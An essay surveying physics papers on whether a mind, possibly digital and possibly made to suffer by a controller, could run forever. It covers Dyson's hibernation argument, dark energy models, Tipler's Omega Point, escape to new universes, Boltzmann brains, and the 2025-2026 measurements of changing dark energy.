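Dyson exchanged emails with Krauss and Starkman for two years, each side looking for errors in the other's calculations. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) concluded that both sides were right, but about different kinds of life. A digital device stores information in separate states, such as the 0 and 1 of a bit, while an analogue device stores it in quantities that vary continuously, like the shape of the groove in an LP record. Dyson accepted that digital life can't last forever, because the energy gap between its states stays the same as the universe cools, and eventually there is too little heat to cross it. He thought analogue life could survive.

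His example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a living cloud of dust grains in space that communicate by electromagnetic signals. Each grain would freeze internally, but the grains could still move relative to each other. The electric and gravitational energy between two grains is inversely proportional to the distance between them, so the cloud spreads out as it cools, becoming a hundred times as wide at a hundredth of the temperature.

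Spreading out gives each grain more possible states. The number of states is proportional to the volume the grain can move in, multiplied by the range of momentum it can have in each of three directions. If L is the width of the cloud, the volume grows as L³. The temperature falls as 1/L, so the range of momentum shrinks as 1/√L in each direction, or 1/L^(3/2) for all three combined. The number of states therefore grows as L^(3/2). When the cloud becomes a hundred times as wide, each grain has a thousand times as many states available. Because the cloud keeps gaining energy levels as it expands, the mind never has to reach the lowest one.

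Dyson had already wanted an analogue memory in 1979, for a different reason. The number of available atoms limits how much a digital memory can hold, and he thought immortality was hardly worth having if one eventually had to forget one's origins. An analogue memory could grow without using more matter. It might record information in the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more digits as the stars moved apart, though the number of digits would grow only as the logarithm of time.

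Krauss and Starkman replied that "over the long haul life is digital", and Krauss told Overbye that nobody knows whether a life form like the growing cloud can exist. This criticism is fair, because Dyson calculated how many states the cloud would have but not how it could use them to think. He also didn't explain how the cloud would hold together. Chance encounters would throw out its fastest grains, just as they throw stars out of galaxies, unless something kept steering the grains back.

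### What this means for digital minds

Dyson and his critics agree that a digital mind running on a computer of fixed size can't go on having new thoughts forever in any expanding universe. Dyson hoped that a different kind of being could. He also suggested that human brains may be partly analogue, in which case copying one into a digital computer might lose some of our "finer feelings". In the abstract of a lecture 13 years later, *Are Brains Analogue or Digital?*, he said that brains are probably analogue. If he was right and suffering depends on what copying would lose, a digital copy of a person might not suffer as the person would.

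But the important distinction may be whether the machine grows, not whether it is analogue or digital. The cloud avoids a fixed energy gap because it grows, and a growing machine could store digital information too. For example, a controller could count each grain as a 0 or a 1 depending on which half of the cloud it was in. As the cloud expanded, moving a grain between halves could take less and less energy. Dyson's argument against digital life assumes that the gap between states stays fixed, but his essay doesn't show that it must.

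The mailing-list post *"analog computer" = useless hypothesis?* quotes a reply to Dyson in which the physicist Lee Smolin suggested another way for digital information to survive the cold. If a machine stored information in its topology, the way its parts connect, the states might remain distinct at arbitrarily low energies. This might preserve a mind's data, but a mind also has to keep changing its data, and Smolin's suggestion leaves open how a machine could do that with ever less energy.

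A digital machine built from a fixed number of parts would have only finitely many memory states, even if it grew in size. So even if its energy never ran out, it could suffer forever only by returning to states it had already been in.

### What if dark energy thins out?

The temperature floor exists because a cosmological constant keeps the same energy density as space expands. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) considers other kinds of dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1, and any value below −1/3 makes the expansion accelerate.

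The temperature of the radiation from the event horizon is proportional to the expansion rate H. Under a constant w, the expansion rate changes according to

dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H².

If w is −1, the right-hand side is zero, so neither the expansion rate H nor the temperature ever falls. If w is even slightly greater, H eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. With w = −0.99, and ignoring everything except dark energy, H would halve in about a trillion years, then halve again over the next two trillion. A hibernating mind needs to cool no faster than t^-1/2, so its surroundings would eventually cool faster than it did. Freese and Kinney conclude that endless thought on finite energy is possible for any constant w above −1. The expansion could still accelerate, and an event horizon could put all but a finite amount of matter out of reach.

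If w changes with time, the answer depends on how fast the dark energy thins out and how much the mind sleeps. Freese and Kinney worked through a family of models in which dark energy comes from a slowly changing field φ, with an energy proportional to φ^n for some negative n. The horizon temperature then falls as t^-q, where

q = |n| / (4 + |n|).

Freese and Kinney assume, as in Dyson's example, that the fraction of time the mind spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature. Its total energy use is then finite only if q is greater than 1/3, which requires n to be below −2. With n = −1, the temperature falls only as t^(−1/5), so the mind would use infinite energy.

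But the controller could make the mind sleep more. Suppose its waking fraction fell as t^(−4/5) while its temperature fell as t^(−1/5). Its subjective time would then be proportional to the integral of 1/t, which is infinite, and its energy use would be proportional to the integral of t^(−6/5), which is finite. Freese and Kinney's condition on n is therefore stricter than necessary. Extra sleep would work for any negative n, though not under a cosmological constant, where the temperature stops falling.

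In these models, w approaches −1, so a long-run value of −1 doesn't by itself rule out endless thought. The density of dark energy is proportional to the square of the expansion rate, so for thought to continue forever on Freese and Kinney's schedule, the density must fall faster than t^(−2/3). With more sleep, a slower fall would be enough.

Freese and Kinney also considered whether quantum computers would change the result. Such computers might use far less energy per thought, but dividing an infinite total by a fixed factor still leaves it infinite. So quantum computing could extend a life enormously, but not endlessly, in a universe with a cosmological constant.

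Freese and Kinney also reply to the finite-states objection. In an expanding universe, the size of the horizon sets the lowest energy that a quantum state can have. If the horizon grows, lower-energy states keep becoming available, and a mind might never run out of them. They call this argument speculative and aren't sure that such a system would still count as finite. The argument seems to help only a machine that grows with the horizon, like Dyson's cloud, because a machine of fixed size has its own lowest energy level however large the horizon becomes.

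Even if life can go on forever, Freese and Kinney think that no individual can, because a finite system can store only a finite number of memories. They may be right if being the same person requires remembering one's past. But a mind that kept losing its oldest memories could be in pain the whole time, so finite memory does not by itself limit how long a mind could suffer.

### Energy from uneven expansion

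Barrow and Hervik (2003), in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, proposed an energy source that might never run out. If space expands slightly faster in one direction than in the others, radiation travelling in that direction becomes colder than the rest. An engine could use this temperature difference to do work. The energy would ultimately come from gravitational waves, ripples in space that keep the expansion uneven.

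The unevenness must not fade too quickly. Barrow and Hervik found that in an open universe, where space is negatively curved and infinite, it can remain a constant fraction of the expansion rate, however small that fraction is. If the engine's efficiency falls with time as t^-γ, the information it can process grows as t^(δ−γ), where δ is a small positive number that depends on how the radiation responds to the uneven expansion. The total is unlimited if γ is less than δ. It is also unlimited if they are equal, but then it grows only as the logarithm of time.

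Barrow and Hervik's calculation is for a region of space that expands with the universe. A machine of fixed size would fill a shrinking share of that region, and by their formulas the share would shrink too fast for the total to be infinite. The engine would therefore have to keep growing, and they don't describe how anyone could build or maintain it. They also treat the entropy the process can generate as a measure of the information a machine could process, without considering how much memory the machine would have.

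Their proposal fails under a cosmological constant because the expansion becomes exponential and smooths out the unevenness so quickly that an engine could get only a finite amount of work from it. Any other cause of permanent acceleration would have the same effect. The proposal also fails in a flat universe full of ordinary matter, and in the main kind of open universe they studied if space closes up on itself. Observations show that the expansion is accelerating now, so uneven expansion could power endless thought only if the acceleration eventually stopped.

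Barrow and Hervik expect lasting acceleration from any kind of dark energy to end information processing, which seems to contradict Freese and Kinney. But they give no calculation for dark energy that thins out. Their argument shows that such dark energy would destroy the energy source they considered. A hibernating mind wouldn't need that source because it would live on stored energy.

### Where the dispute stands

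Dyson, his critics and later researchers agree that a mind confined to a universe with a true cosmological constant can have only a finite amount of subjective time if its thinking produces entropy. This is the best-supported conclusion of the exchange, although it relies on a de Sitter temperature that nobody has measured.

Without a cosmological constant, the answer seems to depend on whether a mind can keep growing. A larger clock can time longer sleeps, a larger cloud has more states, and a larger engine can collect more energy from uneven expansion. But the supply of matter is finite, so the mind would have to grow by spreading the same matter ever more thinly, while still thinking, waking and repairing itself. Nobody in the exchange describes a machine that could do this. Krauss and Starkman don't prove it impossible, since their argument about finite states applies to machines that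 stay the same size.

The papers from 2002 and 2003 made endless thought look possible in more kinds of universe, but they didn't make the mind it would require any more plausible. Freese and Kinney adopt Dyson's scaling hypothesis and his hibernation plan, which needs a reliable alarm clock. Their result is important because it shows that accelerating expansion alone doesn't rule out endless thought, though it doesn't show that anything could think at 10^-20 kelvin.

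All of these plans also need matter that never decays. If protons last only 10^34 years, a mind that began hibernating today on Dyson's schedule would experience about 5 × 10^16 subjective years in that time, compared with 10^42 for the mind running at a speed-up of 10^8.

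## Could a collapsing universe, a new universe or pure chance provide unlimited time?

The limits so far apply to a mind that stays in one expanding universe and runs on whatever energy its controller can collect there. Physicists have suggested a few ways around them. If the universe eventually collapsed, the collapse might supply unlimited energy before the end. A civilization might also move to a younger universe. If neither were possible, random fluctuations might still assemble minds long after heat death, because an endless future leaves time for very unlikely events.

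### Infinitely many thoughts in a finite time

Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before. The mathematician Hermann Weyl asked whether a machine could work this way, as Svozil recounts in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*. We have seen that such a machine would need unlimited energy.

The physicist Frank Tipler thinks a collapsing universe could provide the energy. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he considers a closed universe, which is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a sphere but with one more dimension. Its total energy is zero, because the negative energy of gravity cancels everything else. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more negative, in inverse proportion to its size, so the energy available for other purposes must rise without limit.

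If R is the size of the universe and the available energy is proportional to 1/R, the number of steps a computer could perform before the end is at most proportional to

∫ dt / R(t).

The same integral determines how many times light can travel round the universe. In the simplest closed universe, which contains only ordinary matter, R eventually shrinks as the 2/3 power of the time remaining. The integral is finite, and light that sets off when the universe is at its largest gets only halfway round before the end. But if R shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, the integral is infinite, because each halving of the remaining time adds the same amount.

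Erasing a bit would take more energy as the temperature rises, but the available energy might rise just as fast. If the temperature and the available energy both double whenever the universe halves in size, each halving provides enough new energy for the same number of erasures as the one before.

### Why the collapse must have no event horizons

In a collapsing universe, an event horizon separates places that can no longer exchange signals before the end. An ordinary collapse cuts every region off from the others, so a mind spread across several regions would break up. A mind that shrank to stay within reach of its own signals would run out of memory. Tipler uses a limit on information proposed by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein to argue that, with event horizons, the amount of information the universe could hold would fall to zero in proportion to R².

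Tipler's proposal therefore requires a collapse in which light can circle the universe infinitely many times, so that every place stays in contact with every other. Mathematically, the future of such a universe ends at a single point, which he calls the Omega Point.

In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, Tipler, Graber and colleagues constructed a model with this property by filling the universe with a substance that has negative pressure, one-third the size of its energy density. But they acknowledge that the real universe wouldn't stay so smooth. As its scale factor R shrank, the effective energy of irregularities in its shape would grow as 1/R⁶, and the density of the substance only as 1/R².

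Tipler expects living beings to use these irregularities. The universe would shrink at different rates in different directions, and these beings would nudge it so that light could circle it first one way and then another. They would have to do this infinitely many times.

### Why physicists reject the Omega Point

In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, Tipler accepts that a collapse without event horizons has zero probability unless somebody steers it. He concludes that somebody must steer it, because the laws of physics would otherwise contradict each other. His argument starts from Stephen Hawking's claim that a black hole destroys information when it evaporates completely. Quantum mechanics forbids this loss of information, so the universe would have to end before any black hole had completely evaporated.

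The astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, himself included, don't accept Hawking's claim. If the information escapes from the black hole as it evaporates, the universe doesn't have to collapse. And if known laws conflict near the end of a collapsing universe, it is more likely that one of them stops working there.

The steering mechanism is also doubtful. Tipler took it from the physicist Charles Misner, who suggested in 1969 that light could have crossed an unevenly expanding early universe in every direction, which would help explain why distant regions look alike. Misner later changed his mind. Brehm (2016), in *Bianchi VIII and IX vacuum cosmologies*, proved that in almost every matter-free universe of the kind Misner studied, separate regions are out of contact close to the big bang. Einstein's equations work equally well backwards in time, so regions should also lose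 contact in almost every collapse of this kind. Brehm suspects that exceptions exist, but a universe picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

A more basic problem is that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Tipler concedes that his theory is false if this continues forever. He proposes that our descendants will stop the acceleration by turning matter into energy, which he thinks would cancel the dark energy. This would have to happen everywhere, including in places they can never reach, so he infers that other civilizations must exist about 10 billion light years apart and will do the same. A controller who wanted to torment a mind forever would therefore depend on civilizations beyond its event horizon also converting their matter.

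In a collapsing universe, most of the infinite subjective time would come from conditions that no current theory describes. The background radiation would heat up from today's 2.7 kelvin to about 10^32 kelvin, where physicists expect Einstein's theory of gravity to fail, after the universe had halved in size about 105 times. If each halving allowed the same amount of subjective time, known physics would cover only 105 of infinitely many equal portions. Computers made of atoms would have been destroyed long before the radiation got that hot.

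### Seeing the end of an endless computation

General relativity also allows spacetimes in which somebody could receive the result of an endless computation after a finite wait. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes these Malament–Hogarth spacetimes. Clocks run at different rates on different paths through spacetime. In these spacetimes, one path contains infinitely many years, yet a traveller on another path can reach a point from which all those years lie in the past.

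Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed a setup in which a computer runs forever outside a rotating black hole while an observer falls in. In the idealized mathematics, signals from the computer's entire future reach the observer before they cross a second horizon inside the black hole. If the computer were searching for a counterexample to a theorem, the observer would know by then whether it ever found one.

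This would let a controller witness all of a mind's suffering in a finite time, but it wouldn't make that suffering endless. The computer outside would still need energy and working parts forever. The black hole would also have to last forever, but real black holes should evaporate. Many physicists also doubt that the region near the inner horizon would survive, because signals arriving from an infinite stretch of outside time would be squeezed together and gain enormous energy.

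### Escape to a new universe

In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Garriga, Mukhanov, Olum and Vilenkin look for an escape that doesn't require our universe to collapse. They accept that every civilization must eventually run out of energy, but ask whether it could pass something on to a universe with fresh supplies.

They rely on inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of extremely fast expansion. A field called the inflaton drove this expansion, which ended when the field lost its energy, like a ball rolling down a hill. The energy became hot particles, which was the start of what we observe as the big bang. But quantum fluctuations sometimes push the field back up the hill. Where this happens, space keeps expanding so quickly that, in many models, the total volume still inflating never stops growing. This is eternal inflation,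 and it produces new regions like ours without end.

No signal can reach the other regions that already exist, because the beginning of every region, including ours, lies in the past of everyone inside it. A traveller would need a new inflating region to form nearby. If there is a cosmological constant, Garriga and colleagues expect this to happen occasionally by quantum tunneling. A civilization could leave a message in a very durable container and hope that a new region would engulf it.

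Black holes should also appear at random, about e^(10^122) times as often, where e is about 2.718. That number has more than 10^121 digits. A black hole would almost certainly swallow the container first, so a sender would need more than e^(10^122) containers to have a good chance of success.

Instead of waiting, a civilization could crush a small region of high-energy space around the container and hope that a new universe forms inside the resulting black hole. The probability of success is roughly exp(−1/H²), where H is the new region's expansion rate in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity. Faster expansion makes success more likely but leaves less room for a message, because the container must be narrower than about 1/H or the expansion will tear it apart. Garriga and colleagues calculate that the container can hold at most roughly 1/(12H²) bits.

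The table applies these formulas to different rates of inflation. The third row assumes that a human-like mind needs 8,000 terabytes, the figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

| Inflation in the new universe | Widest container | Most information | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest that known physics can describe, H = 1 | 10^-35 metres | less than one bit | fairly high |
| A common theoretical estimate, H = 10^-7 | 10^-28 metres | 10^13 bits | exp(−10^14) |
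| Just slow enough for one human-like mind, H = 10^-9 | 10^-26 metres | 6 × 10^16 bits | exp(−10^18) |
| Among the slowest in usual models, H = 10^-34 | 16 centimetres | 10^67 bits | exp(−10^68) |

Even a book-length message of about 10^7 bits would have a chance of at most exp(−10^8), so the number of attempts needed would far exceed the number of particles in the visible universe.

A civilization could avoid these odds if it could create an inflating region without tunneling. That would require negative energy, which quantum theory appears to allow only in small amounts or for short times, though physicists have established these restrictions only for simple cases. Alternatively, gravity may have a maximum strength. Every black hole would then automatically contain a new inflating universe, and a controller could drop a container into one. Garriga and colleagues present both possibilities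 as hopes.

### Could a running mind make the journey?

A computer made of atoms couldn't keep running throughout the journey. A proton is about 10^-15 metres across, so only the last row of the table leaves room for any atoms. Even in that case, the end of inflation would fill the new universe with radiation at around 10^15 kelvin, which would break up every atom in the machine.

The mind would have to travel as stored data, in a form that nobody yet knows how to make. Garriga and colleagues consider sending members of a civilization this way, with a device that might reconstruct their bodies and knowledge on arrival. They add that if inflation were fast, the container might have room only for "simplified" representatives. A simplified version of the mind might no longer be able to suffer, or might not be the same mind.

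If the data survived and a restored copy carried on the same mind, the mind wouldn't experience the pause. It would wake with new galaxies to supply its energy, and its total subjective time could be infinite if this happened infinitely often. According to Garriga and colleagues, the chain has some chance of never ending if each civilization has more than one successor on average. If each container succeeds with probability p, a civilization must send more than 1/p containers on average to meet this condition.

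But the controller wouldn't be there to supervise unless the container carried the controller too. The alternative would be to send a machine that shared the controller's goals and could build an industrial civilization from nothing. If the container carried only the mind's data, whoever found it could delete the data or wake the mind and treat it kindly.

Vilenkin later doubted that sending anything would achieve much. Garriga and Vilenkin argue in *Many worlds in one* that a region the size of our observable universe can have only finitely many distinguishable histories, while inflation produces infinitely many such regions. Every history that the laws of physics allow should therefore occur infinitely often. A message identical to ours will appear somewhere by chance whether or not we send it, so they call sending messages "a rather useless activity".

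In an infinite universe of this kind, a controller's success or failure wouldn't determine whether such suffering happened somewhere. That is a weak reason for a controller not to try, because people usually care about what their own actions cause. By the same reasoning, it would be useless to rescue anyone from a fire, since infinitely many identical people will survive identical fires and infinitely many will not.

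### Waiting for chance to reverse heat death

The second law of thermodynamics allows entropy to fall by chance. If all the gas molecules in a sealed box start in one corner, they soon spread out. But they keep moving at random, and after an immense time they will all happen to return to the corner. In the 1890s, the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that any system confined to a limited range of states eventually returns as close as you like to its starting state.

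In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, Lisa Dyson (not Freeman Dyson, who proposed hibernation), Kleban and Susskind apply this to the universe. They assume that dark energy is a true cosmological constant and that the region inside an event horizon is, like the sealed box, a closed quantum system with finite entropy. If so, the region must undergo Poincaré recurrences. Long after heat death, a fluctuation will restart inflation, and stars and living things will form again before everything runs down again.

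The typical wait is about exp(10^120), whether in seconds or years, because converting between them changes the length of this 4 × 10^119-digit number by only about 8 digits. The lifetime of the largest black holes, 10^100 years, is negligible in comparison.

Lisa Dyson and her co-authors regard this result as a reason to doubt their assumptions. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, and a world like ours could arise without a big bang. They estimate that exp(10^100) microscopic arrangements of matter would look like our present universe, but only about exp(10^10) of these could have developed from an inflationary beginning. In a universe that kept recurring, almost all observers would therefore live in worlds that had formed through a series of extremely unlikely events. Since our world seems to have an orderly past, they suggest that the universe may have no true cosmological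 constant.

### Minds that appear by accident

A much smaller fluctuation could produce a single brain in otherwise empty space, complete with false memories of a life. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who considered whether our world might be a chance fluctuation. According to *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008), empty space at temperature T should produce objects of energy E at a rate proportional to exp(−E/kT). For a one-kilogram brain at 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin, the de Sitter temperature once the expansion has settled into its final rate, this factor is about exp(−3 × 10^69). *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) gives values from exp(−10^43) to exp(−10^85), depending on what counts as a brain and on the properties of the space around it.

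A mind formed by a random fluctuation would almost always last only a moment. The probability of a fluctuation falls as exp(−ΔS), where ΔS is the drop in entropy it requires, in units of Boltzmann's constant. To erase one more bit, a mind must start with at least ln 2 more negentropy, so each extra erasure at least halves its chance of appearing. At 10^15 erasures per subjective second, the chance of a mind that lasts two seconds is smaller than that of one that lasts one second by a factor with at least 300 trillion digits.

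There would still be no maximum lifespan. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that lucky fluctuations could keep a civilization supplied with energy for any finite time, though the probability falls sharply as the time grows. In an infinite universe, some civilizations would last longer than any given number of years, but each would eventually end because the chance of being lucky forever is zero.

### Would empty space fluctuate at all?

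Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that Boltzmann brains may never form. Physicists often say that a quantum system "fluctuates" when they mean only that measurements would vary. An electron in its lowest energy state in an atom has no definite position, so a detector might find it in different places on different occasions. But if nothing interacts with the atom, it doesn't change over time.

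On their account, empty space ends up in a similar state. The last stray particles drift past the event horizon, so each region becomes quiet in roughly the time the universe takes to expand appreciably, which is billions of years. The region still has a temperature in the sense that a detector would register one, but no detectors are left, and any placed there would soon reach equilibrium and stop changing. Thinking requires change, so no thinking could occur there.

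This would also rule out the new inflating regions that Garriga and colleagues hoped would engulf their containers, because those regions, like Boltzmann brains, would have to arise from fluctuations that lowered entropy.

*Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) gives two conditions for its conclusion. The first is that the universe has infinitely many possible quantum states. If the region inside the horizon is all there is, and its entropy is finite, particles that seem to leave must eventually return, and so do recurrences and Boltzmann brains. The second is that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, meaning that nothing exists except a smoothly changing quantum state. In some other interpretations, particles could keep moving or random events could keep occurring even in an apparently unchanging vacuum.

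Nobody knows whether the number of states is finite. The limit of about 5 × 10^122 erasures for a civilization inside one event horizon comes from the same finite entropy that makes recurrences possible. Treating that entropy as the total capacity of a closed universe while dismissing recurrence altogether would be inconsistent.

There are other reasons to doubt that recurrences will happen. Goheer, Kleban and Susskind, in *The Trouble with de Sitter Space*, argue that a universe can't stay in its accelerating phase for longer than the recurrence time. If the Higgs field is unstable, our region of space should decay after roughly 10^139 years, long before it was likely to produce even one Boltzmann brain. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) objects to the comparison with a sealed box because it assumes that some lasting observer would see the same laws of change apply for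 the entire wait. The largest known superclusters will collapse within 10^20 to 10^30 years, so nothing that could serve as that observer would survive for more than a tiny fraction of the wait.

Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, describe a universe that would recur much sooner. A quantum state with finitely many energy levels behaves like a set of clock hands, each turning at a steady rate. The hands generally never return to exactly the same arrangement, but they do so on a fixed schedule if all their rates are whole-number multiples of one basic rate. For example, hands that go round every 2, 3 and 5 seconds line up every 30 seconds. The universe would then repeat its entire history exactly, from big bang to collapse, with relatively few Boltzmann brains in between. Carroll and colleagues have to choose the energy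 levels and the starting state to get this result, and they haven't yet explained how space and gravity would arise from them.

### Why chance would not continue one mind's suffering

If recurrences happen, total suffering over all time could be infinite. But it would be spread among separate minds, almost all of them very short-lived, with extremely long gaps between them. In the universe that repeats exactly, a mind that suffers for 80 years suffers for the same 80 years in every cycle and remembers none of the other cycles.

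No controller, cruel or kind, could prevent future Boltzmann brains or make them suffer more, because heat death would have destroyed the controller and all of the controller's machines and records.

A random fluctuation would occasionally produce a mind in exactly the state that would have come next for a victim whose mind had stopped running. If a copy restored from a backup continues the same mind, perhaps this one would too. But a restored copy is in its state because the original was, while the fluctuation would match the victim only by coincidence. Chance would also produce every other continuation of the same mind, including ones in which the pain suddenly stopped.

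If resemblance alone were enough for a mind to continue, death wouldn't reliably end anybody's suffering, because random fluctuations could reproduce the last moments of a human brain as easily as those of a digital mind. A digital mind would therefore be no worse off than a person in this respect.

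## Which future do measurements of dark energy point to?

Unless a mind can escape to another universe, whether it could suffer endlessly depends mainly on what dark energy does as space expands. If the density of dark energy stays constant, the surroundings never get colder than the de Sitter temperature, and a mind can have only a finite amount of subjective time. If the density keeps falling towards zero, so does the temperature, and hibernation might work. If the density becomes negative, dark energy pulls space together and the universe collapses. If the density grows, the minimum temperature rises, and the expansion may eventually tear apart the machine running the mind.

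Until early 2024, observations seemed to fit a constant density of dark energy. Several surveys have since found signs that the density is changing, though the evidence was weaker in late 2026 than in 2025.

### How astronomers look for a change

The ratio w of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, called its equation of state, determines how expansion changes that density. If w is constant, the density is proportional to

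a^(−3(1 + w)),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. At w = −1 the exponent is zero, so expansion doesn't dilute dark energy at all. At w = −0.9 the density falls by about 19% whenever distances double, and at w = −1.1 it rises by about 23%.

To test whether w itself changes, cosmologists usually assume that

w = w0 + wa(1 − a).

Here w0 is the value today, and wa determines how different it was in the past. A cosmological constant has w0 = −1 and wa = 0.

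Astronomers infer w from how fast the universe was expanding at different times. One method uses a map of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. Astronomers measure how large this distance looks in different parts of the map to work out how much space has expanded since the light set out. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, used 14 million galaxies for its 2025 results.

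Another method uses type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all have nearly the same true brightness, so fainter ones must be farther away. They are most useful for studying the last few billion years. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, shows how much matter there was before dark energy had a noticeable effect.

*ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) examines the evidence for and against ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, which is named for the cosmological constant (Λ) and cold dark matter (CDM). Lahav and Shah explain that each kind of data fits a constant dark energy density well on its own, but that each requires a different amount of matter. DESI's galaxies are about 2% closer than the standard model predicts from the microwave background, while nearby supernovae are about 2% further away. A changing w can remove these discrepancies.

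### The evidence up to late 2026

In 2025, the DESI team combined its map with measurements of the microwave background and of supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey. The combined data disagreed with a constant dark energy density at 4.2σ. If the density were constant, chance would produce a disagreement that large about once in 37,000 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery.

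The best fit had w0 = −0.75 and wa = −0.86. With these values, the formula above gives a w of about −1.2 when the universe was half its present size, rising past −1 roughly four billion years ago. Dark energy would have grown denser until then and thinned out since.

The result depended on which collection of supernovae the team used. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how revisions to all three collections have brought them into closer agreement. The table gives the significance of the result for each collection when combined with DESI's 2025 map and the microwave background.

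| Supernova collection | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

For the Dark Energy Survey, astronomers recalibrated the brightness measurements from different telescopes and corrected an approximation for dust. The supernova results alone moved by less than 0.2σ, but the combined significance fell by 1σ. Camilleri and colleagues then merged Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae into a collection of 2,884, which gave a significance of 3.1σ.

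Two other analyses weakened the evidence that doesn't depend on supernovae. DESI's 2025 map and the microwave background had disagreed with a constant density at 3.1σ. In the summer of 2026, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a measurement of the expansion about 11 billion years ago. It used hydrogen clouds, which absorb some of the light from the bright galactic centres behind them. On average, the pattern of clouds should look the same along our line of sight as across it, but only if astronomers use the right expansion history to convert the observations into distances. With this measurement, the disagreement fell to 2.7σ without supernovae, and was 3.2σ with them.

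Soon afterwards, the South Pole Telescope team published a measurement of how the gravity of intervening matter has bent the light of the microwave background. In *SPT-3G D1*, Omori, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the new data agreed better with DESI's map and disagreed with a constant dark energy density by only about 2σ. When they added supernovae, the disagreement was still less than 3σ for two of the three supernova collections.

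The Dark Energy Survey's final results also use the clustering of galaxies and the way gravity distorts their images. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.2σ from this survey alone, 2.3σ with DESI's map, and 3.0σ with the microwave background as well. Without supernovae, the full combination gives 2.6σ. The best fit still had w0 above −1 and wa below zero whichever kind of data was left out. Quanta Magazine's November article on the survey, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), describes the results as not quite fitting the leading theory. Later that month, *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (Mukherjee and More, 2026) reported 2.4σ from a different survey of distorted galaxy images, combined with DESI's map and supernovae but not the microwave background.

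All these results point in the same direction, but they aren't independent confirmations, because nearly all of them use DESI's map and many use the same supernovae.

### The case for a constant

The Cambridge astronomer George Efstathiou suspected an error in the supernova data. He compared supernovae that appear in both Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey, and found that the brightness gap between near and distant ones differed between the two collections. A small error of this kind could look like a change in dark energy.

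The supernova team replied in *Comparing the DES-SN5YR and Pantheon+ SN cosmology analyses* (2025). Part of the difference came from better models of supernovae and the galaxies around them, and much of the rest from corrections for supernovae too faint to see. A survey that misses more faint supernovae needs a larger correction, so the same supernova can properly receive different values in two collections. This seems to answer Efstathiou's specific objection, but the later recalibration showed that he was right to worry about small errors in brightness.

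The error could instead be in measurements of the microwave background. Some of this radiation scattered off electrons on its way to us, and the amount of scattering affects estimates of how much matter there is. Lahav and Shah report values between 0.052 and 0.063 for the optical depth, which measures this scattering. If it were above 0.07, a constant dark energy density would fit the data better than a changing one. Estimates that leave out the Planck satellite's large-scale data give 0.078, but with an uncertainty of 0.013.

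If cosmologists assume that w never changes, the best fit is −0.971 ± 0.021, very close to the −1 of a cosmological constant. If w really rose from well below −1 to well above it, there is no obvious reason for its average to be so near −1, which makes the match suspicious. The simplest theories of changing dark energy also don't allow w to be below −1.

One argument against a constant dark energy density has weakened. Assuming a constant density, earlier data implied that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to less than 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments show that the total is at least 0.058. Omori and colleagues' new upper limit is 0.072, which removes the conflict.

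Cosmologists disagree about how strong this evidence is. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), which measures distances from how galaxies bend light, finds no evidence that w changes unless it includes data from the microwave background. According to Lahav and Shah, a 3.2σ result favours changing dark energy by only about five to one. Someone who had thought constant dark energy ten times as likely beforehand would still think it twice as likely.

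Their verdict of "Not Proven" seems right. The evidence has weakened as the data have improved, as we would expect of a fluke or a calibration error, but it hasn't disappeared. UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring* says the first dark energy results from DESI's full survey should appear in 2027. Lahav and Shah doubt these will reach 5σ. They expect more from the Rubin Observatory in Chile, because it should contribute to a supernova collection about a hundred times as large as all previous ones combined.

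### If dark energy keeps thinning out

If the hints are correct and the formula for w also holds in the future, dark energy would have about a quarter of its present density by the time cosmic distances had doubled. Lahav and Shah calculate that matter would dominate the universe again in about six billion years. The expansion would continue forever, but its rate would fall towards zero.

In that case there would be no event horizon, and the minimum temperature would fall to zero fast enough to meet Freese and Kinney's condition for endless thought. The universe would be roughly the kind Dyson assumed in 1979 for his hibernating mind. The mind would still need matter that never decays, an alarm clock that never fails and a way to avoid running out of states.

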